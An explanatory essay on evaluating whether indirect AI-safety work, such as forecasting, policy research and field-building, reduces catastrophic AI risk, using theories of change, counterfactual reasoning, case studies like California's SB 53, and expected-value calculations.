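# How to judge whether indirect research reduces catastrophic AI risk

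## What indirect research is and why its effect on risk is hard to observe

In AI safety, indirect research is work meant to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by changing other people's knowledge, decisions or careers. It does not make any AI system safer by itself. Forecasters, economists and policy researchers do this kind of work, as do people who run training programmes for the field, if "research" is used loosely. Funders pay for it partly because they believe it makes catastrophe less likely, but that belief is hard to check because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe.

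### Four examples and a contrast

Forecasting is a clear example. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting, usually with strong track records) spent months estimating the chance of human extinction and trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. The tournament did not change any AI system. The institute's stated aim in *About FRI* is to "improve decision-making on high-stakes issues", so any effect on risk depends on somebody reading the forecasts and deciding differently.

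In economics, a typical question is how fast AI could make the economy grow. Forethought, an AI strategy research group, asks what challenges would follow if AI drove explosive growth, beyond the familiar worries about engineered pandemics and AI systems with the wrong goals. It then shares its findings with people who are preparing for advanced AI, and again relies on others to act on them.

California offers an example from policy research. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, and convened an expert working group. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A second bill, SB 53, was an attempt to write those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

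Field-building means increasing the number or skill of people working on a problem. MATS, for instance, is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers. Many of its fellows do technical work on AI models, but the programme itself contributes indirectly, by changing who does that work and how soon they start.

Progress is easier to measure in anomaly detection, a technique for flagging inputs or behaviour unlike anything in a model's training. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses it as a running example. A researcher can apply a detector to an image classifier, score how well it separates familiar pictures from strange ones, and check whether the score rose only because the classifier became more accurate overall. The result is a number, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

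That number is not a measurement of catastrophic risk either. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that researchers who try to raise a safety score can make a model more capable as a side effect, which leaves the net effect on safety unclear. They also count better understanding and a better safety culture among the benefits of technical papers, so one piece of work can have both direct and indirect effects. Indirect work still starts several steps further from catastrophic risk, with a document or a person, whereas technical work can start with a measured change in a system.

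### Risk, and the steps that lead to it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to extinction. People draw the lower boundary in different places. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the legal definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Scholars usually mean something much bigger. The review *Extinction of the human species* describes global catastrophes as events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, only some of which would end in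 extinction. A rule that prevents accidents that kill fifty people might not reduce the risk of extinction, so anyone who claims to have lowered "the risk" needs to specify which one.

A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. The term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* pairs it with its opposite, a security factor. The standard example is war between great powers, which Ord estimates adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next hundred years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. For AI, the risk factors Hendrycks and Mazeika identify include competitive pressure and under-resourced safety teams. Much indirect research aims at conditions like these, and its supporters sometimes compare it to discouraging smoking, and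 technical work to chemotherapy.

A theory of change is a stated causal path from an activity to the result it is meant to produce, with the assumptions at each step. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its guidance for officials who evaluate public programmes, lays the path out as a chain:

- Inputs are the money and the work that go in.
- Outputs are what comes out directly, such as a paper or a training course.
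- Outcomes are the early and medium-term results. For indirect research, the outcome that matters most is a changed decision.
- Impact is the long-term result, here a change in catastrophic risk.

The guidance also suggests writing a negative version of the theory that lists all the reasons each step might fail. This seems especially useful for indirect research, because the last step, its effect on risk, is hard to observe.

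People often mix these levels up. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for charities, gives the example of a well, where digging is an activity and the finished well is an output. The line between outputs and outcomes is less settled, and definitions disagree about whether knowledge gained from a training course is an output. For research, it makes sense to count an outcome only when the work influences a decision, because otherwise every paper that taught a reader something would have achieved one.

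Good research can lead to almost no action. In 2015 a team of advisers warned New Zealand businesses that a global pandemic could disrupt their long supply chains. Two companies paid for a study, the team interviewed senior officials and supply-chain experts, and the resulting public report made detailed recommendations for government and industry. Very little action followed, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How firms can overcome the paradox of preparedness*, and five years later the warning proved correct.

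Uptake is the use of research by someone who makes a relevant decision. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the research or programme, and the effect of the research or programme is the difference between the counterfactual and what did happen. A proxy is something measurable, such as citations or job placements, that evaluators use in place of the risk reduction they cannot observe.

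### Why nobody can observe the final effect

Some effects are easy to observe. The UK guidance describes a project that brings water to a village. If households then spend less time fetching water, the evaluator can credit the project without studying a second village, provided that nothing else would have changed. A report on AI policy is harder to evaluate because it is meant to prevent an event, and many other things are changing at the same time.

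Successful prevention also removes the evidence that there was anything to prevent. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. It also mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as predictions of a disaster that never came. Governments had helped prevent that disaster by acting on the warnings and agreeing, in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, to phase out the chemicals responsible. Ozone is an easy case because scientists could measure both the chemicals and the ozone layer, whereas no comparable instrument exists for the probability that people lose control of AI.

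Extinction would make the record even worse, because nobody would be left to keep it. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes two imaginary civilisations under threat from asteroids. The first looks for asteroids, deflects a few and concludes that its policy works. The second does nothing and, as long as no asteroid arrives, also concludes that its policy works. If one does arrive, nobody survives to revise that conclusion. Every surviving civilisation therefore sees a history without extinction, whichever policy it chose.

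The effect of research on risk can also be too small to observe, even when it is important. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century and that some body of research cuts the chance to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, the research would save about eight million lives in expectation (the number of deaths multiplied by the change in their probability). Suppose also that an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the research worked and that it did nothing, and the century then passes safely. The chance of a safe century was 90.1% if the research worked and 90% if it did not, so by Bayes' rule the observer's confidence that it worked should rise only from 50% to 50.03%. To detect the difference by the usual standards of a clinical trial (5% significance and 80% power), an experimenter would need roughly 1.4 million Earths with the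 research and as many without it, but we have only one Earth to observe.

Forecasters can estimate how much the risk has fallen, and the Forecasting Research Institute collects conditional forecasts, which are estimates of what would follow if a government adopted a given policy. But forecasters' estimates vary too much to measure a small change in risk. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a spread more than a hundred times wider than the change in the example above.

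Track records do not help much in choosing among the forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overstates the probability of very rare events. To have a 95% chance of the first forecaster scoring better, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

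Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such probabilities should not guide public policy. A reply on the EA Forum, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends them on the grounds that they let people state expectations more precisely, reason about events that have no close precedent, and put their reputations at stake. Both sides can be right, because an estimate may be useful for arguing about AI risk and still be far too coarse to show how one research programme changed that risk.

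Evaluators in other fields face a milder form of this problem. *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, by the development banks' Evaluation Cooperation Group, says that the right counterfactual is harder to establish for results further up the chain, because more outside forces affect them. The UK Government guidance says that experiments are less feasible when, among other conditions, the link between programme and result is distant, the expected effect is small, or the effect builds up slowly. Indirect research on AI risk meets all three conditions, so its evaluators have to study the links closest to the research and rely on argument for the rest.

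### Four questions for any claim of reduced risk

A claim that some piece of indirect research lowered catastrophic AI risk has to answer four questions:

1. Was the work used?
2. Did it change a decision?
3. Would that change have happened anyway?
4. Did the change lower risk or raise it?

The California report does very well on the first. The Assembly committee's analysis presents SB 53 as a bill to implement the report's recommendations, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), found key elements of the report in the enacted law. Such clear documentation is unusual. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that it believes its work has affected important decisions, but that it cannot share many of the details. It also reported interest among senior US national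 security officials in its finding that AI could soon match the best human forecasters. The institute may well be right about its influence, but outsiders cannot check, and officials' interest in a finding does not mean they have changed a decision because of it.

The California evidence on the second question is suggestive. Newsom rejected one bill, received the report, and then signed a much narrower bill built around the report's central idea, transparency. But Newsom had asked for the report himself, possibly because a law of that kind already appealed to him. Opponents also influenced the text, since legislators met their objections by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

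The third question is harder to answer. California's legislature had passed a broader bill the year before, and New York's legislature approved a measure similar to SB 53, so there was plainly political demand for some law on frontier models regardless of the working group. Without the group, California might have ended up with much the same law, a later one, a stronger one or none.

The answer to the fourth question depends on whether the alternative to SB 53 was no law or a stronger one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe a particular standard for doing so. If the alternative was no law, there is a reasonable case that the report lowered risk somewhat. If the alternative was a stronger law that would have worked, the report left risk higher than it would otherwise have been, despite its excellent record of uptake.

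Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions.

| Question | Evidence that can help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Was the work used? | Citations in laws and official papers; statements by decision-makers | Private use leaves no trace, and officials can cite a report to justify a choice they had already made |
| Did it change a decision? | Retrospective case studies; surveys; process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by looking for evidence that rival explanations would not predict | Witnesses forget, and many have an interest in the answer |
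| Would the change have happened anyway? | Randomised experiments; comparison with near-miss applicants, the people a programme narrowly rejected | Programmes rarely collect such data, and a single law or treaty has no comparison group |
| Did the change lower risk or raise it? | Causal argument; formal models; expert ratings | All of these rest on judgement about a risk nobody has measured |

An experiment can answer the third question convincingly, but only for results that show up in many people within a few years, such as a change of job. A formal model can estimate effects on catastrophic risk itself, but someone has to assume the numbers that go into it.

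## How researchers argue that indirect work lowers risk

The usual argument for indirect research starts from an important decision and works backwards. Researchers have to explain who will make the decision, what that person lacks, what the research would give them, what they would then do differently, and why that would make a catastrophe less likely. Working in this order may reveal that the decision-maker already knows what is in the paper, or needs something else, such as a draft law or a competent employee. Researchers who start from a finished paper can miss this, because they can nearly always imagine somebody it might help.

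### Working backwards from a decision

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) contains a simple version of this argument. Ben Garfinkel, the research organisation's director, writes that decision-makers in government, industry and civil society often lack basic information about what AI can do now and a full picture of the policies open to them. He thinks the most fundamental shortage is of expert staff. GovAI therefore provides analysis and trains people for careers in AI policy. In 2025, 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship, and alumni of its programmes went on to organisations including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

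A single project makes the reasoning easier to test. In December 2025 Luca Righetti of GovAI published a report on bioterrorism. Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but experts disagree about what the results imply. Written backwards from a decision, the case for Righetti's report might go like this:

- **Who decides:** managers at an AI company, who set the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards.
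- **What they lack:** a way to turn a test result into the probability of an attack.
- **What the research supplies:** a model that does so. Suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.
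- **What they then do:** require safeguards earlier than they otherwise would have.
- **Why that lowers risk:** fewer would-be attackers get expert help.

Righetti's research supplies only the middle step of the argument. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for advice from companies writing safety policies, which is some evidence that the managers want this research. The later steps are less certain. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar median estimates, but all of them were very uncertain, and a manager could read the same estimates as a reason to leave the safeguards unchanged. If one company's model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker might also find another model that will.

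Problems are easier to miss in a longer chain of reasoning. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI policy suffers because so much AI research cannot be replicated. It proposes that policymakers require research to be reproducible. Published results would then become more reliable, so governance professionals would understand AI's capabilities and risks better and pass this understanding on to people who champion effective policy. But the plan depends on an early policy success, which is the kind of result it is meant to produce. It also doesn't explain how effective policy would lower the chance of catastrophe.

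Working backwards is also hard when nobody knows which decisions will matter. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, an essay by a grantmaker, describes only a few intermediate goals as clearly worth pursuing, and reports that the funder had struggled since about 2015 to find grants with a high return. The funder responded partly by supporting scholarships, career advice and professional networks. That is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, but it leaves an evaluator with no particular decision to examine.

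### Assets now, decisions later

In *AI Governance*, the social scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) offers a two-stage model that fits this situation. Research first creates assets, which later help someone make an important decision well. The decision-maker might be an AI researcher, a chief executive, a general or a head of state. The assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing. Researchers can help create these assets without knowing what the decision will be, just as a city can train firefighters without knowing which building will burn.

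Dafoe contrasts two models of how research produces value. On the product model, funders pay for research mainly to get written answers to specific questions. This suits vaccine research, where it is clear what a successful product would be. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from the effects of doing the research on people. Researchers become more competent by working on a problem, thoughtful people gain authority, experts from other disciplines join in, and junior researchers get training and jobs.

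He estimates that the written product accounts for only about 20% of the value of AI governance research, and the other assets for perhaps 80%. For AI safety research, he would give the product a larger share, but still less than half.

Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments tried to arrange it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things no one could have planned for in 1913, such as Soviet espionage, business interest in nuclear energy and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. The most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. Dafoe infers that a blueprint for controlling AI written many years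 ahead would almost certainly fail, but that the people who tried to write it would be better prepared when the time came.

The history supports him on the value of having experts at hand, but it is less encouraging about what they achieve. The negotiations failed after the American representative, Bernard Baruch, distorted the plan and argued for it poorly. Influential experts can also do harm. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had ample expertise and access but, as Dafoe notes, used his control of nuclear information to spread the mistaken belief that the American monopoly would last a long time.

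The model's appeal also depends on where one thinks the danger lies. If a few laboratories will soon build AI far more capable than any human, a small number of people will make most of the important decisions, and it makes sense to concentrate on helping them. Dafoe also takes seriously what he calls structural risks, which arise from competition and incentives without any one person being at fault. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to blitzkrieg and climate change, and no engineer could have prevented either by being more careful. If AI is dangerous in that way, the important decisions are spread across many institutions, and there is more reason to build broad expertise. Dafoe gives weight to both possibilities, so he recommends a diverse portfolio.

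### What could refute the 80% estimate

The figure is Dafoe's personal judgement, and he gives no data for it. He also has a stake in it. 80,000 Hours introduces him as the founding director of GovAI, which benefits if funders believe that training people matters more than publishing papers. But someone who has run such an organisation is well placed to notice what officials find useful.

A bigger difficulty is working out what the percentage means. Suppose a paper earns its author a job advising a minister, and the advice changes a law. Removing either the paper or the author would remove the whole benefit, so each could be credited with 100% of it. Dafoe comes close to this point when he advises field-builders to keep emphasising good research products. The percentage only makes sense when comparing specific options, such as paying established scholars for papers or spending the same money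 on fellowships whose participants never publish.

With a comparison like that, some findings would count against him. Historians could take a set of AI decisions that turned out to matter and trace what the decision-makers relied on. If it was mostly documents by people they had never met, 80% is too high. Some cases would be hard to classify. For example, California's legislators worked from the text of the working group's 2025 report, but that text probably carried more weight because the governor had convened its authors.

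Evaluators could also ask whether former fellows in government make different decisions than the people who would otherwise have had their jobs. If they don't, field-building loses much of its supposed value, even if the fellows hold prestigious positions.

The best measurements comparing the influence of people with that of the research product come from a subject far from AI. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that US city departments had run between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a small change to a government communication, usually a letter or an email. In 2021 the researchers asked the departments whether they had since used what they tested. Where the main staff member from the trial still worked for the city, 33% had used it, compared with 19% where that person had left. The difference is in the direction that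 the field-building model predicts, but it was not statistically significant.

Whether the communication already existed mattered much more. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 changes to an existing communication, but only 6 of the 52 that required a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia, since a change to an existing letter fits easily into what staff already do. If AI policy works similarly, which is far from certain, researchers might do better to propose an amendment to an existing bill than to design a new agency. Neither the product model nor the field-building model offers much guidance on that choice.

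Dafoe writes that the product model becomes more appropriate as particular problems become urgent and demand a written solution. By 2025, California's legislators needed wording for a law on frontier models. His estimate of 80% could therefore have been right in 2020 and much too high five years later. This qualification makes the estimate more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can explain away most counterexamples by pointing to their dates. A claim about one period, such as the grants made in 2026 and the decisions they affect by 2031, would be easier to prove wrong.

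### Diffuse effects and the x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika think that critics who ask indirect researchers to name the catastrophe their work would prevent misunderstand how failures are caused. Older methods of safety analysis look for a root cause that sets off a sequence of events ending in failure, but modern systems have feedback loops, several causes acting at once, and self-reinforcing processes. Anyone who insists on a direct link between a piece of research and a particular failure assumes that causes run in a straight line, and so excludes remote and indirect causes before looking for them.

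Suppose a company releases a dangerous model because of a bug in a filter. The engineer most likely to catch the bug had moved to a product team, managers had cut testing short because a rival was about to launch, and employees who raised concerns tended not to get promoted. Changing any of these conditions might have prevented the release, although it would not have fixed the filter. Hendrycks and Mazeika identify factors of this kind, including competitive pressure, under-resourced safety teams, safety culture, the cost of adding safety features and the judgement of leaders.

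To help researchers think about such effects, they designed the x-risk sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a questionnaire that authors fill in about their own work. It has 15 questions:

| Questions | What the author has to consider |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | How the work should reduce existential risk; which hazards it affects directly; which contributing factors it affects diffusely; a future scenario in which it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life |
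| 5–8 | Possible weaknesses: fragile results, a task at which machines may never clearly beat humans, dependence on human reliability, and a cost that competitors would be tempted to avoid |
| 9–14 | Whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general capabilities, and one way in which it could hasten catastrophe |
| 15 | Any other clarification or uncertainty |

Hendrycks and Mazeika include completed example sheets, one of which covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. The sheet lists standards, test requirements and safety culture under diffuse effects. In answer to the question about hastening catastrophe, it discloses a minor contribution to capabilities research that few authors would mention without being asked. The team had modified a popular software library so that a language model could generate text faster.

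The questionnaire is for technical papers, and some of its questions make no sense for a policy report, such as whether the results depend on hyperparameters (settings of a training run). But the questions about diffuse effects, the future scenario and possible harm apply unchanged. Critch and Krueger (2020) also considered harm in an earlier attempt at this kind of assessment, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They examined 29 directions for technical research and discussed the possible side effects of each. They write that including only directions with no potential for harm would have produced "a very empty document". They describe their method as very far from maturity.

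A claim to have produced diffuse effects may be impossible to disprove. For example, a think tank that publishes a report in favour of independent audits of AI models could claim success whatever happens. If the government requires audits, the think tank can say the report succeeded. If the government refuses, it can say the report changed the terms of the debate, and if no one reads the report, it can say the author became an expert. Each of these claims could be true, but if the think tank would have claimed success in every case, its claim gives a funder no reason to choose this report over another. The argument about complex causes also applies to harm, since a small mistake could cause a distant disaster through the same kind of feedback loops that would let a small improvement prevent one.

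The remedy is to write down in advance what would count against the claim. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest something close to this in their notes on the first question, which they use to invite authors to consider saying what would change their minds. Their sheets for Jiminy Cricket and for adversarial training (a method of making models harder to fool) anticipate objections, but neither names a result that would change the authors' minds. The think tank could do better. Before publication, it might commit to counting the report as a failure if, two years later, none of the twenty officials it briefed can remember the main recommendation, or if companies are citing the report to argue that voluntary audits make a law unnecessary.

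The diffuse effects of indirect work are often easier to check than its defenders imply. Anyone with access to a company can, for example, count the people on its safety team or ask employees before and after a training course whether they would report a problem.

Deadlines are a problem for research that is meant to wait for a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". A proposal for emergency controls on AI could go unread for ten years and then become very important in a week, but it would wrongly count as a failure under a two-year test. Its authors can name a condition instead of a date. For instance, they could say the proposal will have failed if a serious AI accident happens and governments write emergency rules without using it or consulting anyone who worked on it.

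For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked which activity would reduce existential risk most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. A handful disagreed with the project itself because they thought people in the field already spend too much time on theories of impact. They may be right about exploratory work, whose benefits are hard to guess at the start. But in a year-long project with a stated policy goal, half a page on what would count as failure takes relatively little time to write.

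### Does anyone have to adopt it?

A blunter argument is that research lowers risk only when governments and companies act on it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities applies this argument to both technical and policy research in its executive summary of a review that Michael Dickens wrote for it on neglected AI safety projects. It says that spending on implementation is less than a tenth of spending on research. Dickens cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. He thinks policy research is necessary but now has diminishing returns, because people already have some idea of how to regulate AI while very few are writing the legislation or promoting it.

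The ratio of advocates to researchers matters because much research helps only by making advocates more effective. If one report makes every advocate 1% more effective, it adds the equivalent of ten advocates when there are 1,000, but only half an advocate when there are 50. In the second case, the report's author might have done more good by working as an advocate instead.

The 3:1 ratio of researchers to advocates is fairly weak evidence. It depends on sorting people into two jobs that overlap, since many researchers brief officials and some advocates write reports. Green-Lowe also led an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and so had an interest in the conclusion. Even a perfect count would not show where the next person would be most useful. Three researchers for each advocate could be too few if advocates keep running out of workable proposals, or far too many if good proposals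 go unread. It would help to interview legislative staff about the last AI bill they abandoned and ask whether they had lacked evidence, suitable wording or votes.

The word "only" is also too strong. An adviser of the kind Dafoe describes might talk a minister out of a bad idea without anyone adopting a recommendation, and a study might persuade advocates to drop a harmful proposal. But many policy researchers name a law or a company policy as their goal, and the argument is hard for them to avoid.

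The city trials suggest that they should expect a lot of disappointment. These departments had taken part in the research themselves, and adopting the result often meant little more than using a different letter. Even so, DellaVigna and colleagues found that they adopted what they had tested in only 27% of cases. Good evidence barely helped:

| Effect found in the trial | Share of cities that adopted the change |
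|---|---|
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% (10 of 33) |
| Positive but not significant | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Zero or negative | 25% (4 of 16) |

Surveyed experts had expected cities to adopt 47% of the changes that clearly worked. The cities passed over so many of these changes that the average benefit from what they adopted was a third of what it could have been. Adoption is poor evidence that the research was good, at least in this setting, because the cities adopted failed ideas almost as often as successful ones.

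Another disagreement is about how much time is left. Dickens thinks people would ideally spend 10 to 20 years building a field and reaching a consensus before advocating for it, but he doubts there is time before AI transforms society. The same doubt applies to field-building, since someone who starts a fellowship this year may need a decade to reach a senior position. Dafoe's case for field-building is strongest if the important decisions are still far off. Someone who expects them within a few years has more reason to fund advocacy now, or to move experienced people into government. Dickens spent three months on his review and acknowledges having no background in policy, so his allocation of money is best read as a challenge to researchers to explain who will use their work.

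### Putting numbers on a chain

A simple formula makes the assumptions in such an argument visible:

**Expected change in risk = P(uptake) × P(decision changes given uptake) × average signed effect**

P(uptake) is the probability that someone making a relevant decision uses the research. The next term is the probability that the research changes their decision, given that they use it. The average signed effect is the expected change in catastrophic risk, given that the decision changes, and is negative if risk falls.

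Take a policy report with a 30% chance of uptake and, given uptake, a 10% chance of changing the decision. Suppose that a changed decision has a 60% chance of lowering risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.05. The average signed effect is

0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × (+0.05) = −0.04 percentage points,

and the expected change in risk is

0.3 × 0.1 × (−0.04) = −0.0012 percentage points.

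The report lowers risk by 0.0012 percentage points, or about one chance in 83,000. If the risk is human extinction, that saves about 96,000 lives in expectation in a world of eight billion people, so a funder might pay for the report even though it will most likely change nothing.

An evaluator could help estimate uptake by taking a hundred comparable reports and looking for references to them in laws, official papers and officials' recollections. It would be a mistake to use the 27% from the city trials in the formula, even though it is close to 30%, because adoption there meant that the city had put the tested change into use. The figure therefore covers parts of both probabilities in the formula. It also comes from departments that had taken part in the research, and unsolicited reports are probably taken up less often.

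The chance that the decision changes is harder to estimate, because it requires knowing what the official would otherwise have done. Case studies can narrow it down, perhaps enough to tell 10% from 50%, though probably not from 5%. For the signed effect there is nothing to count. Forecasts, models and expert opinion can inform the guess, but it remains a guess, and the sign of the answer depends entirely on it:

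| Change to the example | Expected change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.0012 |
| Uptake rises from 30% to 60% | −0.0024 |
| Chance that a changed decision lowers risk falls from 60% to 30% | +0.00015 |
| A bad decision raises risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.05 | +0.0006 |
| A bad decision raises risk by 0.2 points, and uptake rises to 60% | +0.0012 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the report raises expected risk if a changed decision has less than a one-in-three chance of being an improvement, or if a bad decision adds more than 0.15 points. Neither threshold is far-fetched. Dickens mentions the argument that rules may slow down careful developers while reckless ones carry on, and he believes that talk of AI's importance has already encouraged people to build it. More uptake of a report that raises expected risk makes the damage larger, as the last row of the table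 shows.

The inputs also have to describe the same decisions. Officials probably give way more easily on small points than on large ones, so combining the chance of changing a minor rule with the benefit of a major treaty gives far too high an estimate. An estimate can also be too low, because splitting an argument into many steps and giving each a modest probability can make almost anything look hopeless. This mistake is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Finally, the formula takes the report's conclusions as given, so it leaves out the value of information, which is how much learning something before a decision is likely to improve it.

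Finally, the formula covers only one path, from a document to a decision. If Dafoe is right about the 80%, and that path accounts for the other 20% of the value, then the whole project lowers risk by 0.006 points, of which 0.0048 comes from the people it trained and the authority they gained. A funder who wants to include that 0.0048 needs a separate chain for those people, covering what they are likely to decide and the chance that they make things worse.

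## Common mistakes in these arguments

Supporters of indirect research can overrate it, and critics can underrate it, even when they put a number on every step of their argument. Most of these mistakes are easy to make in good faith, and a single grant application can contain several.

### Overstating relevance

The simplest mistake is to assume that research is relevant to catastrophe because it is about AI. Suppose an economist applies for a grant to study whether chatbots help call-centre staff answer more calls. The economist argues that AI could cause a catastrophe and that society needs to understand AI better. Both statements may be true, but neither connects call-centre productivity to a catastrophe.

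The word "safety" can lead to the same mistake. Andrew Critch, who had co-written the ARCHES report on research directions, argued in 2020 that AI safety covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligence, and that preventing extinction-scale risks is an extreme special case. He scored ten technical fields on how much they help prevent those risks. He gave 1 out of 10 to robustness research, which aims to keep AI systems working when conditions change. He gave 6 to fairness research, which sounds less related to extinction, because he thinks it responds to public demand for rules on AI and so makes such rules more legitimate. He calls the scores entirely subjective, but he justifies them by what each field would change, which is the right thing to argue about.

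The economist could repair the application by naming a link. Perhaps the study would show how quickly companies hand decisions over to AI. A link to a risk factor would be enough, since Hendrycks and Mazeika make a good case that some effects on risk are diffuse.

Other arguments show that people will use the research but not how that use would reduce risk. Kajus (2025), in *What is the theory of change behind writing papers about AI safety?*, asked whether such papers were supposed to reach decision-makers at AI companies, or politicians. Esben Kran, who gave the only answer, said that other researchers build on the papers, companies sometimes use them to release safer models, journalists cite them, and lobbyists use them as ammunition. The route through companies ends in safer models, though Kran thinks it is rarer than people imagine. He doesn't explain how use by journalists or lobbyists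 reduces risk, and a lobbyist can use a paper to support a bad bill as easily as a good one. Leaving out that step is forgivable in a short forum answer, but a funder should expect to see it.

Researchers who are fond of a method may start with it and look for a use. A team that runs prediction markets might ask how markets could help a ministry oversee AI, and then propose a market on whether any company will report a serious incident this year. If the ministry's real problem is that it can't require companies to report incidents, a market price won't help.

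Some tools do fit a problem their users already had. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of research results, uses forecasts to help decide how many participants an experiment needs. Experimenters had to make that decision long before these forecasts were available, and the usual method already requires a guess about how large the effect will be.

A theory of change can fit every possible outcome. A fellowship's organisers might say that alumni in government shape policy, that alumni in AI companies improve safety culture, and that those who leave the field spread its ideas elsewhere. Whatever the alumni do then counts as success. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If 40% of fellows would have entered government without the fellowship, finding that 40% did so is no evidence that the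 fellowship had an effect. The organisers could instead make a prediction that might fail, for example that three years on, the share of fellows working in AI policy will be at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of near-miss applicants.

### Suspicious convergence

In 2016 Gregory Lewis described a pattern he called "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, and Oliver then argues that donating to the opera is the best way to improve that too.

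In an AI version, an economist who has studied minimum wages for ten years might become worried about extinction and conclude that the most valuable thing anyone can do about it is to study how AI will affect minimum wages.

A claim that the same project is best for two goals is suspicious even if the goals are related. Suppose there are 50 possible projects, and that being the best for labour economics makes a project ten times as likely as any other to be the best for lowering catastrophic risk. The best project for labour economics still has only a 10 in 59 chance, or 17%, of being the best for lowering catastrophic risk. Lewis gives two reasons why the best project for one goal tends not to be the best for another. Excelling at one goal often means sacrificing the other, as when a thrower trains in ways that reduce running speed. There are also so many runners-up that one of them will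 probably do better on the other goal.

Keeping the same work after a large change in goals is a warning sign, but the economist may still be right. Lewis warns against treating bias as proof of error, and weaker claims are much less suspicious. It would not be surprising if a project that is excellent for labour economics were also fairly good for AI risk, or if ten years of experience made it the best use of the economist's time.

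Lewis's examples came mostly from charity for people and animals. He could not think of good ones from work on the long-term future or from "meta" work, which helps other people do good, and he suspected that his own bias or a selection effect was the reason. Indirect research on AI risk falls into both categories, and there is no obvious reason to think it is immune to the same mistake.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

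Suppose the organiser of a $400,000 conference guesses that it has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the conference would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $50 each. If the chance is really one in a billion, it would save eight lives, at $50,000 each. If the conference is slightly more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it, the expected effect is negative. The organiser cannot tell which of these cases is true, so the estimate of $50 per life is low almost entirely because the world's population is so large.

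Some arguments depend on a tiny probability that someone made up, which is a mistake. A small probability is fine when there is data to support it. Regulators, for example, can estimate the chance that a flight will crash because they have records of millions of flights.

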